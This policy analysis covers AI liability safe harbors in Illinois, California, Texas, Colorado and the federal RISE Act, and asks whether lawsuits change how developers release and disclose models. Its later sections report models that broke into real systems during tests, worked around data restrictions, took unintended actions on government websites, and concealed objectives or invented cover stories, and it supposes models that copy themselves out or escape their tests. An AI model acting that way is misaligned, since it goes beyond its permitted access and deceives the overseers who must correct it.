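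The bill's political prospects were poor from the start. The Secure AI Project said 90% of the Illinois residents it polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability, though the poll question was broader than the bill. In April, Cunningham told Politico that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief for developers.

Niedermeyer said in written testimony in May that OpenAI did not support the safe harbor, according to *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer. She explained that the company had testified in support of the bill's contribution to a coordinated approach but had not mentioned the safe harbor, and that some people took its silence as an endorsement. Her explanation is hard to accept in full, because protection from liability was the bill's central provision and its sponsor had described the bill as "an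 initiative of OpenAI."

The Illinois Senate extended SB 3444's committee deadline three times, then returned the bill to the Assignments Committee on May 22 without a recorded vote, according to the bill's official history (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). The state enacted SB 315 instead. Zimmermann reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed SB 315 (*Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026).

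Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have independent audits every year. The requirement starts in 2028 and comes with rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that the auditors check whether companies follow their own standards, so a clean audit of a weak framework would not mean much. Lawmakers also amended the bill to clarify that it creates no civil liability, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Illinois therefore imposed safety duties without giving developers immunity or creating a new right to sue them.

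### Publishing enough to qualify

A developer that earns protection by publishing documents has a reason to disclose just enough to qualify while leaving out whatever would help a plaintiff. SB 3444 made this easy by asking for a "high-level summary" of the protocol and a summary of the tests done under it, and by letting developers make "appropriate" redactions for security, trade secrets and proprietary information. It did not appoint anyone to check those redactions.

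Suppose a developer's protocol lists 20 standard tests, and the model passes them all. A researcher then runs a separate experiment and finds that the model sometimes copies itself to outside servers. The developer could publish the 20 results and argue that the bill did not require it to report the experiment. If the model later escaped and caused a disaster, the victims would have to prove recklessness without knowing about the best evidence of it. They could demand internal records only if a judge let the case proceed that far.

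A developer could greatly reduce its expected liability by leaving an unfavorable experiment out of its disclosures. Suppose the released model has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. If full disclosure would raise victims' chance of proving recklessness from 5% to 50%, it would raise the developer's expected liability from $1 million to $10 million. The omission is risky, because proof that the developer hid the experiment could persuade a jury that it was reckless. But a developer that feared this outcome could instead forbid the experiment. Not knowing the result would help it keep its protection, for the same reasons that fear of lawsuits discourages testing.

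Lawmakers could reduce this problem by withdrawing protection from any developer that omits a serious danger it knew about. They could also require developers to give regulators an unredacted copy to compare with the published version before an accident happens.

#### The RISE Act

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act (S. 2081), a federal bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would limit redactions more strictly, allowing them only for trade secrets unrelated to safety (Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis, *Rise Act Text*). The bill would make a developer immune from civil liability for errors when a learned professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its AI product to serve a client.

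To qualify for the RISE Act's safe harbor, a developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification before deployment and keep both current. VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* says the model card covers training data, test results, intended uses and limitations. The specification contains the system prompt and other instructions that shape the model's behavior. The developer would also have to tell professionals about the product's limitations and how it fails, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*.

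Disclosure could do more for safety here than under SB 3444, because the people who read the documents also choose which products to buy. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), a release from the senator's office, emphasizes that professionals would remain responsible for the advice they give. A doctor who could be sued for a wrong dose has a reason to avoid a product with a high error rate, so its developer would lose sales. The third parties whom SB 3444 would have left without compensation had no such influence over developers.

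But a careful professional cannot catch every error. Suppose an AI product recommends 100 dangerous doses and doctors taking reasonable care catch 80 of them. The patients given the other 20 could not recover damages from the developer, which would be immune, or from their doctors, who were not negligent. The developer would have a reason to prevent those 20 errors only if they hurt sales, and doctors who were not liable for them might not pay much for a better product. The bill was still in a Senate committee in June 2026.

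### Certification and California's SB 813

An outside audit can make a safe harbor depend on what a developer does as well as what it publishes. California considered this approach in SB 813. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the original version, under which the attorney general would have designated private organizations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, certification would have been a complete defense to any claim except one for intentional misconduct. Unlike SB 3444, this version would have protected developers from claims over small harms as well as catastrophes, even when the claim was for recklessness.

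The certifiers were supposed to verify that developers took "heightened care," a much higher standard than publication. It is less clear whether they would have enforced it. Each organization applying to be a certifier would have audited its own independence from the AI industry, and the attorney general could not have modified the applicant's plan. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, thought only a handful of organizations, including itself, had the necessary expertise. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which are rarely allies on liability, both opposed the bill.

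Competition between certifiers could lower the level of care a developer needs to qualify for the safe harbor. In the example with four levels of care, suppose one certifier demands thorough care and another accepts basic care. A developer would choose the lenient certifier, spend $2 million on care rather than $10 million, and cause $20 million of expected harm rather than $5 million. The attorney general could have revoked a certifier's designation after a certified model caused significant harm, which would have given certifiers some reason not to be lenient. But the developer would have kept its defense if the model was certified at the time of the injury, so the victims would still have gone uncompensated.

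Legislators weakened the protection in stages. By May 2025, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), certification created only a presumption of reasonable care. Because a plaintiff could rebut it, developers would have some reason to take more care than the certifier requires. Suppose the certifier requires good care and victims can always trace the harm. Thorough care costs another $4 million, and juries would never find it careless. Thorough care is worthwhile for the developer only if juries would overturn the presumption for good care more than 40% of the time, and a presumption that weak would not reassure many developers.

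The version of SB 813 that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 contains no safe harbor. The state will designate "independent verification organizations," but developers do not have to hire one. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which makes the fact that a company had an audit under a recognized standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A jury can therefore treat a serious audit as evidence of care and give little weight to a superficial one, so developers keep some of the incentive to hire an auditor that a safe harbor would have given them.

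The law also lets a company pay the organization that assesses it, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. A developer can therefore choose a friendly auditor, which the plants in the Gujarat experiment could not do. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a related law, AB 1405, requires a state registry of AI auditors by 2029, and that OpenAI supported both laws. A software industry trade association opposed them, warning that California would have a separate system while national and international standards were still developing.

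### Finding and fixing problems in Texas and Colorado

Texas and Colorado tried to reward companies for discovering their own violations. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, bans certain intentional uses of AI, such as encouraging people to harm themselves. A company has a defense if it discovers a violation through feedback or testing, including attempts by its own testers to make the system misbehave. Discovery through an internal review also counts if the company substantially follows a recognized framework for managing AI risks, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

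Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered discrimination by AI systems used for important decisions such as hiring. To use its defense, a company had to both find and fix the violation, and follow a recognized framework. But the act never took effect in that form. Transformer reported in May 2026 that the governor had signed a replacement, about six weeks before the original was due to take effect.

Both defenses apply to enforcement by the state attorney general, not to negligence suits by victims. Texas's penalties are at most $200,000 per violation, plus daily fines for continuing violations, so its defense should have little direct influence on how a frontier developer releases a model. The two laws are more useful as templates for a broader safe harbor.

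A safe harbor may not reduce harm if it only requires developers to find problems, not fix them. The model in the earlier example has a 10% chance of having a flaw that would cause $100 million of harm. A test costs $1 million, and a $3 million fix works half the time. If the developer could escape all liability just by finding the flaw, it would pay for the test and skip the fix, and the expected harm would stay at $10 million. If it also had to apply the fix when it found the flaw, it would spend $1.3 million on average, and the expected harm would fall to $5 million.

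Even then, the developer would have no reason to do more. A $10 million fix that always worked would cost $7 million more than the cheaper fix and prevent another $50 million of expected harm, but the protected developer would choose the cheaper one. It would also release the partly fixed model however little the model was worth. Under strict liability without the safe harbor, a developer that had found the flaw and had only the cheaper fix would withhold any model worth less than $53 million.

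Following a recognized framework doesn't ensure that a developer will make safe release choices. NIST's framework describes how an organization should identify and manage risks, but it doesn't set a maximum acceptable level of risk. Two developers could both follow it and reach opposite decisions about whether to publish the same model.

| Law or bill | What the developer must do | What it gains | Status |
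|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publish a protocol and a report, and follow the protocol before release | Immunity for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly | Back in committee since May 2026 |
| Federal RISE Act | Publish and maintain a model card and specification | Immunity for errors when professionals use the product | In committee in June 2026 |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Obtain certification | A complete defense, except for intentional misconduct | Legislators removed it |
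| California SB 813, as enacted | Have an audit under a recognized standard | Evidence that a court can consider | Signed in September 2026 |
| Texas AI act | Find the violation through testing, feedback or a qualifying review | A defense against state penalties | Took effect in January 2026 |
| Colorado's 2024 AI act | Find and fix the violation, and follow a recognized framework | A defense against state enforcement | Replaced before it took effect |

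### When a safe harbor could improve safety

The best argument for safe harbors is that they can protect honest testing. In the earlier example where juries triple the damages for a known danger, testing the model raises the developer's average cost from $10 million to $16.3 million. If a law removed only the extra damages, and only for a developer that fixed what it could and told regulators about the remaining danger, the average cost with testing would fall to $6.3 million. That is less than the $10 million without testing, so the developer would test. Victims could still recover their actual losses, and the developer would still withhold a model that was not worth its remaining risk.

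This safe harbor works because it removes the penalty for knowing about a danger while still making developers pay for harm they cause. Under a negligence rule, lawmakers would also have to define skipping a reasonable test as careless. Otherwise, a developer might still be better off not knowing about the danger.

The argument that safe harbors reduce uncertainty is harder to assess. Suppose a developer takes thorough care with a model, but juries influenced by hindsight find the developer careless after every accident. Releasing the model would cost the developer $15 million, including $5 million of expected liability. If the model is worth $12 million to the developer and $20 million to other people, the developer withholds it and society loses $17 million in net benefits. A safe harbor for thorough care would lower the developer's cost to $10 million, so the developer would release the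 model. But the developer would also release a model worth $12 million to itself and nothing to anyone else, which would leave society $3 million worse off.

Legal certainty is therefore most valuable when models bring large benefits to outsiders and lawmakers know what thorough care involves. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* warns against deciding too early what the rules should be and who judges whether companies are making a good-faith effort. For instance, a standard written for chatbots might not require developers to test whether an agent can escape its test environment. If meeting that standard gave complete immunity, developers would have little legal reason to check for this danger. Legislators could reduce this risk by making the protection expire after a year or two unless an independent body had updated the standard.

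Someone also has to pay the victims. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested requiring AI companies to carry insurance, according to PPC Land. A legislature could combine this requirement with a safe harbor by protecting a careful developer only from claims above its insurance coverage. Weil warned in the same report that if the government covered the most extreme risks without safety regulation like that for nuclear power, it would in effect be giving up on reducing them.

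A safe harbor could encourage hosted access if it covered only monitored models. In the strict liability example with poor tracing, expected liability is $8 million for hosting and $4 million for open release. If protection for careful monitoring cut expected liability for hosting to $2 million, hosting would carry $2 million less liability than open release instead of $4 million more. A developer that saved $1 million by publishing would then host the model. But people harmed by hosted models would recover only a quarter as much as before, and the developer would have less reason to make those models safe in ways the safe harbor's conditions did not cover. A subsidy for monitoring could shift the choice of release by the same amount without reducing victims' compensation.

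## Have AI developers changed their releases because of liability?

Liability rules and safe harbors affect safety only if developers think about lawsuits when they decide what to release and publish. The best evidence of this would be a statement from a company or one of its employees giving a legal reason for a decision. A change soon after a lawsuit or a new law is weaker evidence, because bad publicity often comes at the same time and could also explain the change. Behavior that merely fits the theory is weaker still, because outsiders can't tell whether a company published a model to win customers or to make itself harder to sue.

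Companies also choose which reasons to give for their releases. If an executive wrote that publishing a model would make the company harder to sue, plaintiffs could use that statement against the company, while reasons such as safety and openness sound good both in court and in the press. A company's silence about liability is therefore weak evidence that liability played no part.

So far the clearest effect comes from copyright law, and it concerns what developers disclose rather than how they release their models.

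### Copyright suits and secrecy about training data

Copyright owners have filed more than forty suits in American courts against developers of generative AI, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Does Using In-Copyright Works as Training Data Infringe?* The owners usually allege that a developer copied protected works to train a model, and the developer usually argues that the law permits this as fair use. That defense succeeded only in part in the first two rulings on it, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. Anthropic later settled *Bartz* for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books.

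A copyright owner who sues has to show that the developer copied a particular work, and a published list of training data can provide much of that evidence. Suppose a developer trained a model on 100,000 books and might owe $3,000 for each, or $300 million in all. If publishing the list raised the owners' chance of recovering that money from 20% to 80%, it would add $180 million to the developer's expected liability.

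*Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies and public-interest groups commonly cite the threat of litigation when they share less about their data. According to EleutherAI's *The Common Pile v0.1*, researchers at some companies said lawsuits had kept them from releasing work on training data. These stated reasons are secondhand, and the companies are unnamed. EleutherAI's own public dataset, the Pile, included a collection of pirated books and went offline under pressure from copyright owners, according to Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons*.

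EleutherAI believes copyright lawsuits have not meaningfully changed what companies train on but have drastically reduced what they disclose about it, which would be a perverse effect of liability. Developers could have responded better by training on openly licensed and public-domain text. EleutherAI and its partners spent two years assembling a replacement dataset from such text, and small models trained on it performed about as well as similar models trained on unlicensed data.

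Lawsuits are not the only reason for the secrecy. OpenAI withheld almost everything about how it trained GPT-4 in March 2023, citing competition and safety, months before authors began suing it over their books. Baack and colleagues call the lawsuits one of several factors. The lawsuits probably strengthened a trend that competition had already started.

Secrecy about training data does some harm to safety, but the harm is limited. Some developers warn that their models might help someone build a weapon, and EleutherAI points out that auditors need information about the training data to check whether a company has filtered out the dangerous material. But a list of the books in the training data would not show whether a model will help someone build a weapon.

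### Do companies hide risks or just trade secrets?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 kinds of public information about their main models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Much of the fall may come from changes in the index rather than from companies generally becoming less open. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new. The researchers also made several indicators stricter and added companies that disclose little, such as xAI and Alibaba. Only seven companies submitted their own reports, compared with 14 the year before.

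Changes in individual companies' scores are somewhat more informative, though the new indicators affect them too. Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost two to six points, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. An industry-wide rise in legal risk would not easily explain such different results.

Wan and colleagues suggest that liability discourages companies from reporting risks. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, which help to sell the models, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. The researchers reason that publishing risks could invite lawsuits from people those risks later harm. This is their inference, and no company told them so. Bad results would also hurt sales, which gives companies a reason to withhold them even without the threat of lawsuits.

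The detailed scores allow a rough test of whether fear of accident claims is the main reason for secrecy. If it were, the companies sued most often should disclose the least about risk.

| Share of indicators satisfied | OpenAI | Anthropic | IBM | Average of 13 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its data | 8% | 25% | 100% | 31% |
| Computing power used | 0% | 0% | 100% | 26% |
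| Capabilities | 25% | 25% | 75% | 40% |
| Risks | 60% | 60% | 100% | 32% |
| Safeguards in the model | 80% | 80% | 80% | 37% |

OpenAI, the defendant in most of the chatbot suits, disclosed much more than average about risks and safeguards. It disclosed very little about its data, which fits the copyright explanation. It also disclosed nothing that counted about computing power. Nobody is likely to sue a company for revealing how many chips it used, so competition must explain OpenAI's secrecy about computing power, and may explain much of its secrecy about data.

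IBM scored 95 overall, so the law does not prevent a company from being open. Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's own choices matter more than pressures on the whole industry. IBM is not a typical case, however. A company loses little by describing its training data if it expects inspection to find no problems, and IBM's advertising contrasts its models with others trained on pirated data. IBM also sells to businesses that want assurances about a model's origins.

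The effect of regulation is clearer in what companies write about risk. Google's safety framework now covers harmful manipulation, one of the risks specified in the European code of practice. Wan and colleagues treat this as evidence that the code has influenced the content of disclosures, though they doubt that it had increased the amount of disclosure by the time they finished scoring.

### Who publishes weights, and why?

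OpenAI would be a good candidate to move toward open release if liability pushed developers that way, but it still offers its flagship models only through hosted access. It published the weights of two smaller models in August 2025, three weeks before the parents in *Raine* sued. Competition explains that decision better than liability does. In January 2025, after the success of an open model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source. The company then postponed its open models to run more safety tests, and Altman noted that it could not take the weights back once they were released.

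Meta's history doesn't fit the liability theory well either. It adopted open release in 2023, before anyone had sued over a chatbot's part in a suicide. Mark Zuckerberg explained in 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business and that he did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system. In 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Both statements make the company look good, but they are consistent with its commercial position.

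In 2024 Meta said it would not release its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union because regulation there was too unpredictable. Its 2025 license for Llama 4 still withheld rights to the multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU, although they could use products that other companies had built with them. Meta's concern was regulation, apparently over personal data in particular, rather than compensation for accidents. Still, a license restriction lowers Meta's legal risk without making the model safer, and it doesn't stop anyone in Europe from obtaining a copy.

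The leading Chinese labs seem to publish model weights as part of their strategy for growth, not as a substitute for hosting. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described openness as part of a culture that attracts talented researchers, and free weights help a little-known company win users abroad. In theory, a Chinese lab can stay out of reach of American courts by publishing weights instead of hosting the model for American customers, but the leading labs do both. Alibaba and DeepSeek published the weights of the flagship models that Wan and colleagues scored, and both also run consumer apps and sell API access.

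#### Moonshot's weaker hacker

Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot, a Chinese startup, removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data before publishing its weights. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The threat of lawsuits can hardly explain this precaution, because Moonshot, as a foreign company publishing open weights, already had very little expected liability in the United States.

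Moonshot had other reasons to be careful. Fears of AI-powered hacking were growing when it made its announcement, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). A major attack using its model could have damaged its reputation or led governments to react. It also stood to gain credit for the precaution. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) describes Moonshot's launch post as a frank account of how the company measured and reduced the model's ability to write working attacks.

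The precaution was modest. The previous model had scored 33% on the same test, so Moonshot gave up less than a fifth of the improvement. The model it released was still far better at hacking than the previous one. The case is good evidence that developers take some care without a serious threat of lawsuits, but it doesn't show that they take enough.

### Safeguards after the chatbot suits

The chatbot suits provide the best evidence that liability can work as intended. In October 2024, as Megan Garcia's suit became public, Character.AI announced that it would direct users who mentioned self-harm to a suicide prevention line and change the models minors used. OpenAI published its plans to handle crises better on the day the *Raine* suit was filed in August 2025, and launched parental controls about a month later. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting minors have open-ended conversations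 with its chatbots.

The timing is too close to be a coincidence, but lawsuits come with news coverage and political attention. Character.AI said its ban followed news reports and questions from regulators. California had also just enacted SB 243, which lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. The dates don't show how much each pressure contributed.

However, some of the publicity came from liability suits. The complaints in *Garcia* and *Raine* gave reporters long, detailed excerpts from the conversations. If the allegations in *Raine* are correct, OpenAI's monitoring had already detected the teenager's messages about self-harm, but the company announced the new protections only after his parents sued.

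OpenAI responded by trying to learn more about its users, contrary to what the theory of deliberate ignorance predicts. It began developing a system to estimate whether a user is a minor. In October 2025 it also published an estimate that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Wan and colleagues note that OpenAI disclosed significantly more than Anthropic about how its models affect users' mental health. A plaintiff could use the estimate to show how much OpenAI knew. But the company published it along with evidence that its newest model handled such conversations better, so the disclosure also helped its defense and reputation.

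These changes show that developers added safeguards under pressure, but there are no figures from before and after to show how many deaths or injuries the safeguards prevented, if any. The suits also provide little evidence of what a developer would do after an anonymous attack with an open model.

### Anthropic's disclosures

In 2026 Anthropic repeatedly published evidence that could be used against it. In July it announced that some of its most powerful models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic later released a transcript of one incident so that others could study it. Its researchers had edited the transcript to make it clearer that the targets were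 real, and the model, Claude Mythos 5, still took offensive actions. The lawyers in the cybersecurity study discouraged written reports, so they probably would not have recommended publishing such evidence.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes less serious cases, in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites and worked around restrictions on data, sometimes on government sites. In one case it told a police department that it might have information about a homicide and left the contact fields blank, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). By disclosing the case, Anthropic made the harm easier to trace, because the police would otherwise have had trouble connecting the tip to the company.

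Anthropic said it believed in being transparent about what its models do. It did not name the organizations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. But it notified every government agency concerned, and those agencies could then decide whether to take legal action.

This is strong evidence against the idea that fear of lawsuits always leads developers to hide what they know, but weaker evidence about how they would act after serious harm. Anthropic said the October cases had minimal impact, so the damages at stake were probably small, and a leak might have harmed it more than a voluntary report. Its reputation for safety is also commercially valuable. Anthropic might have disclosed less if the same agents had shut down a hospital. California's suit accusing OpenAI of hiding incidents came five weeks after the October report, so it cannot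 have prompted that report, but it gives every developer a reason to report future incidents.

Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors can sue a company that does so if it leaves out an important risk. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October 26 filing devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's. Anthropic warned that its models might improve too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, which could lead to safety incidents, regulatory intervention and damage to its reputation.

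The filing doesn't show that liability changed any release, because companies list risks whether or not they act on them. It does show two kinds of liability pushing disclosure in opposite directions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the filing says Anthropic's models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company's ability to measure their alignment may decline. An injured person's lawyer could quote that admission to prove that the company knew of the danger. This gives the company a reason to leave it out, but shareholders might sue if it did. A developer that stays private has much less reason to fear shareholder lawsuits.

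### Are developers keeping models internal to avoid lawsuits?

Some developers are considering whether to stop releasing their strongest models. Mills (2026) describes the debate in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on more than two dozen sources. Her sources gave safety reasons, saying the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests and sometimes hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for it. Keeping a model inside the company would also be one way to reduce legal risk, because American products liability doesn't cover internal use. But Mills reports no legal reasons, so the debate is evidence of concern about safety and not of an attempt to avoid liability.

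Developers could have financial reasons either to release a model or to withhold it. A developer gives up sales by withholding a model, and employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. But keeping a model to itself might help a developer stay ahead of competitors in research.

Using a model only internally also gives a developer little protection from lawsuits. OpenAI is now defending itself in court over the Hugging Face break-in, which unreleased models carried out. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training.

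Some people favor a compromise in which outsiders use the strongest models only through products for businesses, science or mathematics. A developer could choose this for almost any motive, because it would bring in revenue, keep the model under the developer's control and avoid the consumers who file most of the lawsuits. How a developer limits its internal work may be better evidence of its motive. A developer worried mainly about lawsuits would restrict public access but let its own researchers use the model freely, while one worried about losing control of the model would slow its internal work too. Anthropic says it has slowed internal work at least once, by delaying the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security.
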